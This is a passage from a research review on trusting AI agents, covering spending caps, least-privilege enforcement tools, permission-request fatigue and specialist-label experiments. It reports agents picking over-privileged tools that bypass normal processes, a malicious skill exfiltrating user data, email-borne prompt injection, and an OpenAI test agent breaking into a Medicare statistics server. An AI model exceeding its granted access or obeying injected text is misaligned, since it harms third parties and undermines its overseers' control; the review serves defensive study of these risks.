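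This makes the capped assistant the safer choice over a wide range of error rates. It can lose at most £500 a day. An uncapped assistant would have a higher expected loss than that if its daily chance of emptying the £40,000 account were above 1.25% (500/40,000). By the rule of three, the owner would need about 240 days without such a failure to be 95% confident that the chance was below that level, whereas the cap limits losses from the first day.

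The limit also applies if a fraudster has manipulated the model. Parkinson and colleagues note in their review of older research on access control that a budget limits how much access someone can use in a given period, whatever their intentions.

However, the loss can grow to £500 × *d* if nobody notices the errors for *d* days. An owner who checks the account every week could lose £3,500, and one who never checks could lose everything in 80 days. The assistant could also spend £500 just before midnight and another £500 just after.

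Many other harms remain possible. The assistant could:

- pay a supplier on the list twice, or pay for goods that never arrived
- overlook a bill, so that the electricity company cuts off the supply
- reveal one supplier's prices to another
- record payments wrongly and cause an error in the tax return

The cap even adds a problem, because the assistant cannot pay an urgent £1,200 repair bill without the owner's help.

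Trusting the assistant to lose no more than £500 a day is therefore separate from trusting it to pay the right bills. The first depends on the bank, and the owner can test it by trying to make the assistant pay a listed supplier £501. The cap is no evidence that the assistant will pay the right bills. If the cap led the owner to stop checking the accounts, the owner's trust in the bookkeeping would be unwarranted on Jacovi and colleagues' causal account.

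### Software that enforces the limits

Several research groups have built systems that enforce limits on an agent from outside the model. Progent, which Tianneng Shi and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses ordinary code to check every tool call against a set of rules. Each rule allows or forbids a particular tool and can set conditions on the arguments. If the code blocks a call, it can send the model an explanation so the agent can try another way. Progent can tighten the rules automatically during a task but needs approval to loosen them. Shi and colleagues report that no attack in their tests succeeded with Progent in place, and that agents were about as useful and as fast as without it.

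For the invoice assistant, a Progent rule could allow a payment only if the payee is on the list and the amount is below £500, but somebody has to write that rule correctly. MiniScope, which Jinhao Zhu and colleagues presented later in 2025, reduces this work by using the permissions that online services already define. An email service might have one permission for reading messages and a broader one that also covers sending and deleting them. MiniScope arranges such permissions in a hierarchy, finds the narrowest ones that cover the tools a task requires, and asks the user to grant them, much as a phone asks before an app uses the camera. In tests on tasks modelled on ten popular applications, it made agents only 1–6% slower. However, its limits can be only as precise as the permissions a service offers. If a bank has a single permission to "make payments", MiniScope's choice of the narrowest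 permission will not produce a £500 cap.

Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), from Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, hides dangerous tools until a task needs them. It works in four steps:

1. Developers describe what each tool needs, what it produces and how risky it is. Reading is low risk, a change that the user can reverse is medium risk, and sending, deleting or paying is high risk.
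2. For each risky tool, they specify what must be true before the agent may use it. The user might have to confirm the recipient of an email, for example.
3. During the task, the program looks for a sequence of tools that leads to the goal. Each tool costs one point, plus a penalty of λ for medium risk or 4λ for high risk. The developers choose λ according to how cautious they want to be.
4. The program shows the model only the tools it needs next, and withholds a risky one until the conditions from step 2 hold.

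With λ at its default value of 2, one high-risk tool carries a penalty of 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 points. Five low-risk tools carry a total penalty of 5 points, so the program selects the longer, safer sequence if both reach the goal.

RACG also protects against text from strangers. An email might contain an instruction to forward the user's files, but the model cannot do this if it has no forwarding tool at that moment. In Iyer and Suresh Babu's tests, which included seven widely available models, RACG prevented every unauthorised exposure of a high-risk tool and every targeted attempt to trigger one, and agents still completed the tasks that required authorisation. The protection failed when text from an attacker could count as the user's confirmation, so developers must ensure that only trusted steps can give confirmation. RACG also doesn't check the values passed to a tool. Once the owner had confirmed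 a supplier, the invoice assistant could still pay ten times the right amount, so it would need a rule like Progent's as well.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's actions with a declared purpose. It examines "skills", packages of instructions and code that people download to extend an agent. One skill's declared purpose was to record sessions of focused work and chart them, but the skill also instructed the agent to send the resulting report, along with details of the user's computer, to an outside recipient.

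SkillScope first maps the steps in a skill and flags those that do not fit the skill's description. It then generates plausible user tasks and runs each one with the flagged step removed. A step is excessive if the user's request did not authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. Finally, SkillScope rewrites the skill so that the step runs only when a request calls for it. Wu and colleagues found excessive steps in 6,590 of 68,312 published skills, or nearly 10%. In their tests, rewriting reduced the number of excessive actions by 89%, and the skills could still complete every legitimate task. The remaining 11% could still include serious actions, such as sending out a password.

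### Agents that choose more powerful tools than they need

Systems like these determine which tools an agent can use, but the agent may still choose a more powerful one than it needs. Yang, Bu and colleagues measured how often this happens in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026). They wrote 544 simulated tasks and gave agents six tools for each, three with limited privileges and three with greater ones. Any of the six could complete the task. In one task, the agent has to change an employee's manager. The limited tools use the normal personnel process, while the powerful ones bypass it, for instance by writing directly to the database.

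The limited tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the limited ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 65% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Errors were an important cause of GPT-5.2's use of powerful tools. It started with a powerful tool in only five tasks. In 13 tasks it switched to a powerful tool after trying one limited tool, and in 35 it switched after trying two.

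Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably stop them from choosing over-privileged tools. This training reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 42% to 7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50% to 61%. Yang and colleagues had more success when they trained models specifically on tool choice, first showing them examples of cautious choices and then rewarding them for completing tasks with limited tools. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell from 65% to 27%, with almost no loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. That rate would still be too high for an agent with access to a company's payroll.

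Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tried a remedy that required fewer resources on the same tasks in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026). They labelled each tool as able to read, write or administer, and gave it a privilege cost from 1 to 10. In some runs, they also instructed the model to use the least powerful tool and to retry after an error. The first call to each limited tool always failed, and a second call always succeeded. The table shows results for the five largest models they tested.

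| Model | Chose a powerful tool too early: no help | With labels | With labels and instruction | Finished without a powerful tool: no help | With labels | With labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38% | 19% | 3% | 19% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 19% | 6% | 1% | 4% | 6% | 31% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18% | 6% | 2% | 6% | 14% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 2% | 0% | 51% | 52% | 66% |
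| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 1% | 1% | 12% | 15% | 20% |

Labels alone made most models try the limited tools first, but the models often still switched to a powerful one later. Qwen3.5-397B, for instance, would try each of the three limited tools once and then use a powerful one, even though retrying any limited one would have worked. The instruction to retry did more to prevent this. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction alone worked at least as well as the instruction with labels. Claude's completion rate was low because it usually stopped after three errors and reported that it could not finish, which is safe but leaves the user without a result.

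Labels that gave each tool's typical response time did not reduce over-privileged choices in any model, so the reduction seems to have come from the information about privilege. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels can supplement enforcement but not replace it. Both studies used simulated tools, and neither included the leading models of late 2026, which may choose more carefully.

### The Medicare breach

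An agent may also gain access that nobody gave it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was on a test run that involved researching public spending on medicines, according to *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026).

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI's agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to obtain unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had found a way to run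 commands on the server without a password. The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. The company told the government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI's email.

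Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports. In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator with the power to penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly.

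The agent's narrow, harmless task did not restrict its access, though stricter limits were technically possible. Bengio and colleagues describe how OpenAI runs Codex, its coding agent, in an isolated environment with network access off by default. An agent that researches public spending needs the internet, so its operator would have to restrict it more selectively. A list of approved websites that included the Medicare site would not have been enough, because the agent broke in through the site's public reporting page. The operator would also have had to limit the kinds of request the agent could send, for example by allowing it only to open published pages and download published tables.

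Australian officials had no practical way to check what limits the agent was under. They depended on OpenAI to search its own records and tell them what it found.

### Working out what a task needs

To apply least privilege, someone has to know what a task requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is hard even for simple requests. In one example, a user asks an agent to post a comment on a numbered problem report saying that the work is done. The agent's access to the site should allow it only to open that report and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same report, and the agent only needs to read it.

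Software could handle the change by clearing the agent's memory and working out new permissions from scratch. This is secure, but the agent loses everything it has learned. The software could instead adjust the permissions as the conversation continues, but by then the agent may have read text that a stranger wrote to influence it, and the software must not let that text affect the new permissions.

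Many requests are also ambiguous. If the business owner writes "sort out this month's invoices", they might want the assistant to pay every invoice, or to list them and query any that look wrong. Software that treats this as a request only for a list will refuse payments the owner intended, while software that treats it as a request to pay everything may allow a payment the owner would have questioned.

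As with chatbots, researchers therefore need to measure wrong refusals as well as dangerous actions. Iyer and Suresh Babu measure wrong refusals with an "over-block rate", the share of tasks needing authorisation that fail because the agent never gets a tool it could legitimately have used. A model can also seem restrained because it is failing at its tasks. When Parkinson and colleagues added privilege labels, Llama-3.1-8B's over-privileged choices fell from 13% to 4% of tasks, but its completion rate fell from 82% to 45%. After an error, it often tried to use tools that did not exist.

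### Harmless permissions that combine

Permissions that each look reasonable can be dangerous together. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege is insufficient for agents because they can influence one another. Suppose the invoice assistant cannot edit the list of approved suppliers but can add notes to suppliers' files, and a second agent, which cannot make payments, updates the list from those notes. If a false invoice led the assistant to write a misleading note, the second agent might add a fraudster to the list. The restriction to known suppliers would then no longer stop the assistant from paying the fraudster, though the £500 cap would still apply.

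Parisel proposes mapping an organisation's agents to find such combinations. The map links two agents if their combined permissions span sufficiently distant or sensitive parts of the organisation and they can interact, either by exchanging messages or because one can write to something the other reads. Security staff can then follow the links to see which permissions an agent might reach through others. The method identifies possible routes but does not show that agents would take them. Parisel illustrates it with an example but does not test it in a real organisation.

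A single agent can also hold a dangerous combination. Parkinson and colleagues apply the Agents Rule of Two, a guideline under which an agent should have at most two of three things within one session: exposure to text from untrusted sources, access to sensitive data, and the ability to communicate externally or change something. In their scheme, an agent that has read untrusted text counts as exposed to it until the session ends, because the text stays in its working memory.

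The invoice assistant breaks this rule despite its single purpose. It reads documents from outsiders, has access to the company's finances and sends money. The owner could divide the work between two sessions. One would read each invoice and fill in a form with a supplier number and an amount. The other would use those values to make the payment without seeing the invoice. A false invoice could still lead to a wrong amount on the form, but any instructions in it would not reach the session that makes the payment.

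### Building agents for one application at a time

Some security researchers think developers should concentrate on agents built for a single application. Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argued in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees. Application-specific agents can be useful and still resist attack, because their designers can arrange the work so that untrusted text cannot trigger an important action. Splitting the invoice assistant into two sessions is an example of this kind of design.

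Christodorescu and colleagues explain why a fixed purpose helps. A phone app usually performs a known set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and show them to users at installation. Other people can examine the code to see whether the app needs them all. A general agent has no such list or fixed program to examine, because it works out what to do after each request. Relying on the model to refuse unauthorised access is not a good substitute, because even if it refuses correctly 99% of the time, an attacker can keep trying until it makes a mistake.

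However, a single purpose does not ensure that developers will request only the permissions they need. Most of the GitHub workflows with excessive permissions presumably had a specific job, and so did the skills that Wu and colleagues examined. The purpose makes it possible to identify excess permissions, but someone still has to look for them and remove them.

Some single-purpose applications are inherently risky. An email assistant has only one job, but it reads messages from strangers, has access to private correspondence and can send replies. A developer could make it safer by requiring the user to approve every reply, or by preventing it from acting on anything it reads, but it would then save the user less time.

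Another reply is that a general agent could be narrow during each task. Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent a small set of permanent permissions and lending it others temporarily. Each loan would use part of a budget, and powerful or risky permissions would use more. The owner would set an outer limit in advance, and some combinations would be unavailable regardless of the remaining budget. If this worked, the same agent could pay invoices in the morning and edit a website in the afternoon without holding both sets of permissions at once. But the proposal is untested, and it needs a reliable way to tell which permissions each task requires.

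The case for application-specific agents is strongest for repetitive work with serious consequences, such as paying invoices, because a developer can specify the necessary permissions in advance and test them. It is weaker for research or programming, where an agent often discovers what it needs only after it has started. A fixed list of permissions would often stop such an agent from finishing, but letting it ask for more would leave the decision to the user, who may approve the request without much thought.

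## Permission requests and whether users read them

An agent that asks before it acts relies on its user to decide what it may do. Phone apps have worked this way for more than a decade. The phone's operating system enforces the limits, so an app without permission to send text messages cannot send any. But the phone's owner may not know which permissions an app has, or what they allow.

### Permission lists on Android phones

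In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions once, on the last page before installation. Users could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users online and watched others install apps on their own phones. In both groups, about 17% looked at the permissions. In the observed group, 42% did not know the list existed.

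People also misunderstood what they read. Each survey respondent answered three questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 3% got all three completely right. One permission let an app make phone calls, but it appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". Almost as many respondents thought it let the app charge their credit card as knew it allowed calls.

Three of the people Felt and colleagues observed said they had stopped checking permissions. About 90% of apps displayed permission warnings, so a warning did little to distinguish a suspicious app from an ordinary one. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) warn in *Android Permissions Remystified* that people who face too many requests in harmless situations may get used to them and approve everything afterwards.

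*Studying the Effectiveness of Android Application Permissions Requests*, by Benton, Camp and Garg, describes two online experiments in which the number of downloads strongly affected whether people installed an app. The permission list was ineffective, even with an extra written warning. A high download count is poor evidence of what an app does with someone's contacts.

The list could still help people who never opened it. Six of the 25 people in the laboratory study had learned about permissions from user reviews or news articles. Felt and colleagues suggest that the roughly 20% who noticed and understood permissions could protect everyone else by complaining in reviews. A few attentive users would then make the app's limits clear to the rest, much as regulators and campaigners do for privacy notices, but only if the complaints appeared before most people installed the app.

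### Reasons given for a request

iPhones asked for a permission when an app first needed it and let the developer add a sentence explaining why. Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014), in *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior*, tested these explanations on more than 700 smartphone users. People approved more requests when the developer gave a reason, but the content of the reason made no significant difference. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on permission explanations, puts the increase from giving a reason at 12%.

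Under Jacovi and colleagues' causal account, trust that comes merely from the presence of a reason is unwarranted, because the user would approve just as readily if the developer replaced an accurate reason with an empty or false one. The presence of a reason might be weak evidence of honesty if honest developers are more likely to give reasons, but any developer can add one. *SCOPE* points out that developers can word these reasons however they like, and describes earlier research that found vague and misleading language in iPhone apps' requests to track their users.

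People do react to whether a request makes sense to them. Android users denied unexpected permission requests on their own phones more than twice as often as expected ones. A narrow, well-known purpose helps users recognize requests that don't fit. If a torch app asks for someone's contacts, the owner can see that it doesn't need them for its purpose, whatever reason the developer gives. Knowing the purpose of a general assistant doesn't help its user judge requests in this way.

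### Twenty students and a general-purpose agent

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science students to use it for five tasks. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

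| Task | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder of documents | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit as a final assignment | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email was the clear exception. OpenClaw sent it without showing a draft, and all 20 students raised this as a concern. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which users may be satisfied with the agent's work but still wish it had asked before acting.

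A mistake in the final assignment could have harmed a student more than a clumsy email, but for the assignment the agent only recommended a file, which the student could check. The email went to someone else, and the student couldn't take it back. The study can't show which of these differences mattered most. Students also rated the email task the least successful, so their lower trust may partly reflect a worse result.

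The sample was very small, and all the students were at one university. They did the tasks in the same order, with invented documents and a test email account. There might have been no exception if OpenClaw had displayed a draft. Still, the students trusted the agent more with some functions than with others. Lee and See's advice to match trust to a machine's particular functions may therefore come fairly naturally to users of general-purpose systems, at least when they have just seen each function at work.

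The ratings measure how much students wanted to be asked, but not how carefully they would have read the requests after the hundredth email.

### How often users approve an agent's requests

The most extensive figures on approval come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, gives a figure of 97%.

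Many users also turned off permission requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Some of this increase may come from people changing a default they never liked, and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

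Users can also switch off checks without realizing how much they have allowed. By June 2026, 43% of active users of the command-line version had given standing approval to commands that run code in a programming language such as Python. Such code can do nearly anything the user can, so this is close to approving every command.

### Inattention or a good record

A high approval rate may be a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. It could also reflect reasonable learning, since someone who has watched an agent run thousands of harmless commands has good grounds for expecting the next one to be harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may also approve requests just to keep their work moving.

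The approval rate alone does not show whether users read permission requests. Suppose 1% of requests deserve refusal. A careful user who refuses all of those and 2% of the harmless ones approves about 97% overall, as does a user who reads nothing and refuses 3% at random. To tell them apart, researchers need to know how often each user approves a plainly dangerous request.

Anthropic tested whether users read permission requests in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request on screen with a clearly dangerous command, which the agent never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

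These results favour inattention as the explanation. A good record can justify reading fewer requests, but not approving a dangerous command after reading it. The records in these sessions also weren't very long. By the rule of three, 50 harmless requests in a row would only put the rate of dangerous ones below about 6%, which is too high if one command could delete a company's database.

However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the test while arguing for automated review, a feature that makes its product more convenient.

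Other figures from Anthropic fit the learning explanation better. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Some may have stopped checking every step and started watching for problems instead. But people who approve each action in advance have less need to interrupt. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction, so only some of these interruptions would have prevented harm.

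A better test of whether users learn from an agent's record would vary that record. Researchers could give some users a reliable agent and others one that made visible mistakes, then have both agents make the same dangerous request and measure how long users spent reading it and how often they refused. If users had learned from the record, those with the unreliable agent would read more carefully and refuse more often. If they were approving out of habit, the two groups would differ little.

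### Asking only about actions that users cannot undo

Asking less often can reduce fatigue. In *How to Ask For Permission*, Felt, Egelman and colleagues proposed guidelines for choosing how a phone should grant each permission. Their preliminary evaluation suggested that phones could show fewer warnings. An agent could similarly reserve its questions for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or permanently deleting a file.

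Asking only before irreversible actions could remove nearly all requests. In its February report, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions in a day would ask about four times. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification of the actions. Nearly half of them were in software engineering, so the share could be higher in other work.

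The design fits what the OpenClaw students wanted, but the study did not test whether they would read the rarer requests. The design would also miss some actions that matter to users. An agent could read someone's private messages without asking, because reading them changes nothing, even though that person cannot undo the loss of privacy. Someone must also classify each action correctly. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests a less drastic change, in which each request shows whether the user could recover from the action.

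### Setting rules in advance

Users could also decide once and let software apply the decision. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such standing rules with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant as it handled a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions.

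One group approved or refused every action. For another, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| Design | Average number of requests | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent, including setup |
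|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review, with some requests | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The rules reduced the number of requests but gave the weakest protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the action came up. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group did so under an "allow" rule.

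Participants may have chosen "ask" over "never" partly because the categories were broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also an airport ride that the user needed. This can't explain the choices about private information, where 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" even though "never" would have blocked both unrequested actions and nothing useful. Still, choosing "ask" was understandable because they did not know what the assistant would try to do.

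Some approvals were probably reasonable. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they hadn't requested but many travellers might welcome. The day was also imaginary, so nobody lost money or privacy. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rules showed a statistically significant difference from approving every action but not from automated review.

Rules for a single task might work better than standing rules, because users would know more about what the agent needed. Anthropic's figures offer some indirect support. Claude Code users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. People reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring a different method, so this does not show that they notice dangers. But they do appear to engage more with plans than with individual actions.

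### Plain-language summaries

Many requests are hard to judge even when users read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request gave them too little information. Requests typically showed a command instead of its effect on the user's files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves whatever code the script contains.

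A permission request could describe the action in plain words, such as "delete 200 photographs", instead of showing the technical command. All of Yan's participants saw descriptions like this, which named the data, recipient or amount involved. Those who decided on every action still approved 40% of the unrequested actions. No group saw technical commands, so the study cannot show how much the plain wording helped.

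Summaries can also be wrong. Yan separately built a program that used an AI model to sort an agent's tools into plain-language categories. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the program let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked. A user who read such a summary in full could still approve something they had meant to forbid.

### Leaving the decision to another model

Claude Code now has a separate model review most risky actions, and Anthropic made this the default for many users in August 2026. In the test with paid testers, the reviewing model blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped six that the model had missed. Using both checks together would have caught 89.6%.

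The software developer Simon Willison agreed that automated review is better than constant permission requests, but noted that it still let through 11% of the commands. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Describing that version, Anthropic warned that automated review was no replacement for careful human review where mistakes could have serious consequences.

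How a system handles flagged actions also matters. In Yan's experiment, the reviewing model flagged all seven unrequested actions but referred them to the participants, who approved 46%. Claude Code instead blocks the action and usually looks for a safer way to continue. This protects inattentive users better, but they have to trust a reviewer whose decisions they rarely see.

Yan also asked participants how much control they felt they had. Ratings were high in all three groups and did not differ reliably, even though the people who wrote their own rules had let through the most unrequested actions. Participants gave these ratings before they saw a list of what the assistant had done.

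## Experiments that label a system a specialist

Researchers can more directly study the kind of gap Yan found between perception and fact by changing what they call a system without changing the system. Any rise in trust must then come from the label.

In 1996, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and Glenn Leshner published an early experiment of this kind, which used television sets. Griffin describes it in *The Media Equation*, a chapter of a communication textbook. All participants watched the same two tapes, one of news reports and one of scenes from comedies such as *Cheers*. Half watched both on a set labelled "News and Entertainment Television". The others watched the news on a "News Television" and the comedies on a separate "Entertainment Television".

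Viewers of the specialist sets found the news more interesting, important and informative, and the comedies more relaxing and somewhat funnier. They even rated the picture's clarity and colour higher. Reeves and Nass took this as evidence that people respond to machines much as they do to other people, and so give a set labelled a specialist some of a human expert's authority. However, the participants rated programmes and did not say whether they would depend on anything. The specialist group also used two sets while the generalist group used one, so the conditions differed in slightly more than the label.

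### Wine shops and virtual assistants

Koh and Sundar applied the idea to online shopping, where a customer deals with several layers of technology at once. In *Heuristic versus systematic processing of specialist versus generalist sources in online media* (2010), they gave 140 people a wine-shopping task with a "web agent", a program that advises shoppers. Some participants had an agent presented as a specialist, and others had a generalist. Those with the specialist put more trust in the agent, the website and the product descriptions.

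*Effects of specialization in computers, web sites, and web agents* (Koh and Sundar, 2010) describes a second experiment, with 124 people, that varied the specialisation of the agent, the website and the computer. Specialisation in each of these layers affected trust and the time people took to decide on a purchase, and the layers also influenced one another's effects. Each of the eight combinations had only about 15 people, so the details of how the layers interact are uncertain.

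Koh and Sundar asked whether a specialist source leads people to process information less carefully. Psychologists distinguish heuristic processing, in which people follow a rule of thumb such as "experts are usually right", from systematic processing, in which they weigh the information itself. Either could explain the greater trust in the product descriptions. Shoppers may have used the rule of thumb, but a careful shopper who cannot taste the wine might also have reason to give a specialist's description more weight. Decision times do not show which kind of processing people used, because people may decide quickly when they skip the details or when the details are clear. The experiments are therefore better evidence that specialisation raises trust than of how it does so.

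Later studies used animated shop assistants. Liew and Tan (2018), in *Exploring the effects of specialist versus generalist embodied virtual agents*, had 132 students visit an online shop that sold several kinds of product. Students who met specialist assistants rated the assistants' expertise and information more highly than students who met one generalist did. They also trusted the website more and were more inclined to buy, and these effects were stronger for women.

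Tan and Liew (2020), in *Designing Embodied Virtual Agents as Product Specialists in a Multi-Product Category E-Commerce*, found similar benefits with 122 participants, but their analysis also showed that some of the gain came from the number of assistants and not from their speciality. The specialist shop had several assistants, each of which introduced itself as a specialist and covered one category, while the generalist shop had only one. Having several made the shop feel more sociable, which raised trust in the website. A fairer comparison would have given the generalist shop the same number of assistants.

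### An AI nurse and ChatGPT

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg ran a much larger experiment in July 2025, with 1,502 American adults (*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, 2026). They preregistered it by recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data.

Each participant read three conversations in which people asked for health advice: whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, whether to go to hospital with chest discomfort, and whether to freeze their eggs. About a third read that the advice came from a licensed nurse, and another third that it came from an "AI nurse", custom-trained with medical data to simulate a health professional. The rest read that it came from ChatGPT, which the researchers described as a general-purpose system not built for clinical use. The advice was the same whichever source was named. The researchers had drafted all the conversations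 with ChatGPT and then edited them.

The averages below for credibility and for following the advice come from the cholesterol and chest discomfort conversations. Participants rated the source itself after reading all three conversations.

| Rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the patient should follow it (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
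| Competence of the source (1–7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the source (1–7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

The human nurse did better than both AI sources on every measure. The AI nurse scored slightly below ChatGPT each time, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Judging by the standard errors, any gain in credibility from the specialist label was probably smaller than a tenth of a point. The researchers excluded anyone who could not identify the source, so the participants had not overlooked the label.

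Whether the advice was surprising affected credibility about as much as whether it came from a human or a machine. Some participants received advice that matched common expectations, while others received accurate but surprising advice, such as to eat full-fat dairy products and cut down on carbohydrates. Credibility averaged 3.46 for the expected advice and 3.12 for the surprising advice.

The specialist label did seem to matter to people who were sceptical of medicine. Landrum and colleagues measured scepticism with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". More sceptical participants rated the AI nurse as more competent, with a correlation of 0.18. Scepticism had no significant correlation with the perceived competence of ChatGPT or the human nurse, although more sceptical participants rated the human nurse as less benevolent.

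Landrum and colleagues suggest that the AI nurse appealed to sceptics because it combined signs of medical expertise with independence from the medical establishment. This is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory and a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ratings. The AI nurse and ChatGPT tied overall, but the results imply that sceptics slightly favoured the AI nurse and the least sceptical people slightly favoured ChatGPT.

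### A medical label in China

An experiment in China that finished days before the American one began gave a different result. In *More AI, Less Care-Seeking?*, Jiang, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked 2,790 people to imagine seeing a family doctor about a persistent headache. The doctor used either a general-purpose language model or a medical one, and gave it a small, medium or large role. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to keep seeing that doctor.

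| Role of the AI | General-purpose model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helps with the patient's records; the doctor decides | 5.24 | 5.58 |
| Makes suggestions; the doctor checks them | 5.19 | 5.38 |
| Decides; the doctor follows its plan | 4.16 | 4.66 |

The medical model scored higher in every role, but a doctor who used no AI scored highest, at 5.94. The paper gives two conflicting estimates of the medical model's overall advantage, 0.15 points (not statistically significant) and 0.35 points (statistically significant). The averages in the table fit the larger estimate.

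The descriptions differed in more than the label. In the smallest role, for instance, the general-purpose model organised records, while the medical one highlighted abnormal results. In the largest role, the medical model had a link to authoritative databases. Participants may have responded to these features rather than to the word "medical".

The AI's role also affected people's willingness to stay with a doctor more than its speciality did. They were more willing to stay with a doctor whose general-purpose model only organised records than with one who let a medical model decide. They seem to have cared more about limits on the AI's authority than about its speciality, at least when reading about an imaginary appointment.

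### Why the results differ

Familiarity might explain why ChatGPT did as well as the AI nurse. Most Americans had heard of ChatGPT, whereas the AI nurse was new to everyone. If familiarity through use were the reason, people with more experience of generative AI should have favoured ChatGPT more, but Landrum and colleagues found no significant sign of this. However, their question covered all generative AI tools, and someone can trust a famous name without having used the product. The Chinese descriptions named DeepSeek and ChatGPT as examples of general-purpose models, and the medical label still did better.

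Landrum and colleagues also point out that each participant saw only one source, which may have made the difference between the two AI systems harder to notice. People who saw both might have preferred the specialist. But the Chinese participants and the shoppers in Koh and Sundar's three-layer experiment also saw only one version, so seeing a single source cannot by itself explain why the label made no difference in America.

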